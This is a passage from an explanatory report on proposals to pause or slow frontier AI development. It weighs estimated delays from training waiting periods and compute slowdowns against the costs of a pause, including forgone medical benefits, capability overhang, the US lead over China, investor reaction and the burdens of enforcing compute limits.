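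Amodei's proposed waiting period would interfere with research more directly, because companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Lifland reports that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

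Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has promised to try, would delay it by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

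Slower growth in compute across the whole industry might achieve more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks AI can complete, which grows half as fast if compute for training and experiments does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this length has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 11-fold in two years, compared with about 3-fold at half the rate. But the model assumes that better software alone can't cause a runaway acceleration, which looks less safe to assume now that METR attributes most of the recent speedup at Anthropic to AI.

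### What a pause would cost

A pause would delay the benefits of better AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. There is no reliable estimate of the total harm from this delay, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on.

Suppose advanced AI would save 20 million lives a year, roughly a third of all the people who die, and a one-year pause delays this by a year. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the pause saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than:

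20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could easily believe that a year of safety research would achieve this, but someone who puts it at 0.1% could not, because the research could lower the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. The figure of 20 million is hypothetical, and a pause that stopped only the largest training runs would do less harm, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing models.

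A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If developers keep discovering better methods that they are not allowed to use, their models may improve very quickly once the pause ends. This is known as an overhang. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the danger from the later rapid progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would also restrict research into better training methods to reduce the overhang.

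One drawback for the United States is that limits would reduce its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American companies. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on American computing power to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

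Investors do not seem to have minded a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day anyway. A pause of several years would probably worry investors much more. They had just put $81 billion into Anthropic's stock market debut, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and many presumably expected the company to keep producing better models.

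Enforcement would also have drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues warn that some ways of governing compute could centralise control over an increasingly important technology. A reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP affects a few rich companies that can easily afford the paperwork, so it can be justified even if compute is only a crude measure of risk. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would put many universities and small businesses under supervision, which would be hard to justify unless the danger was very large and other countries accepted the same limit.
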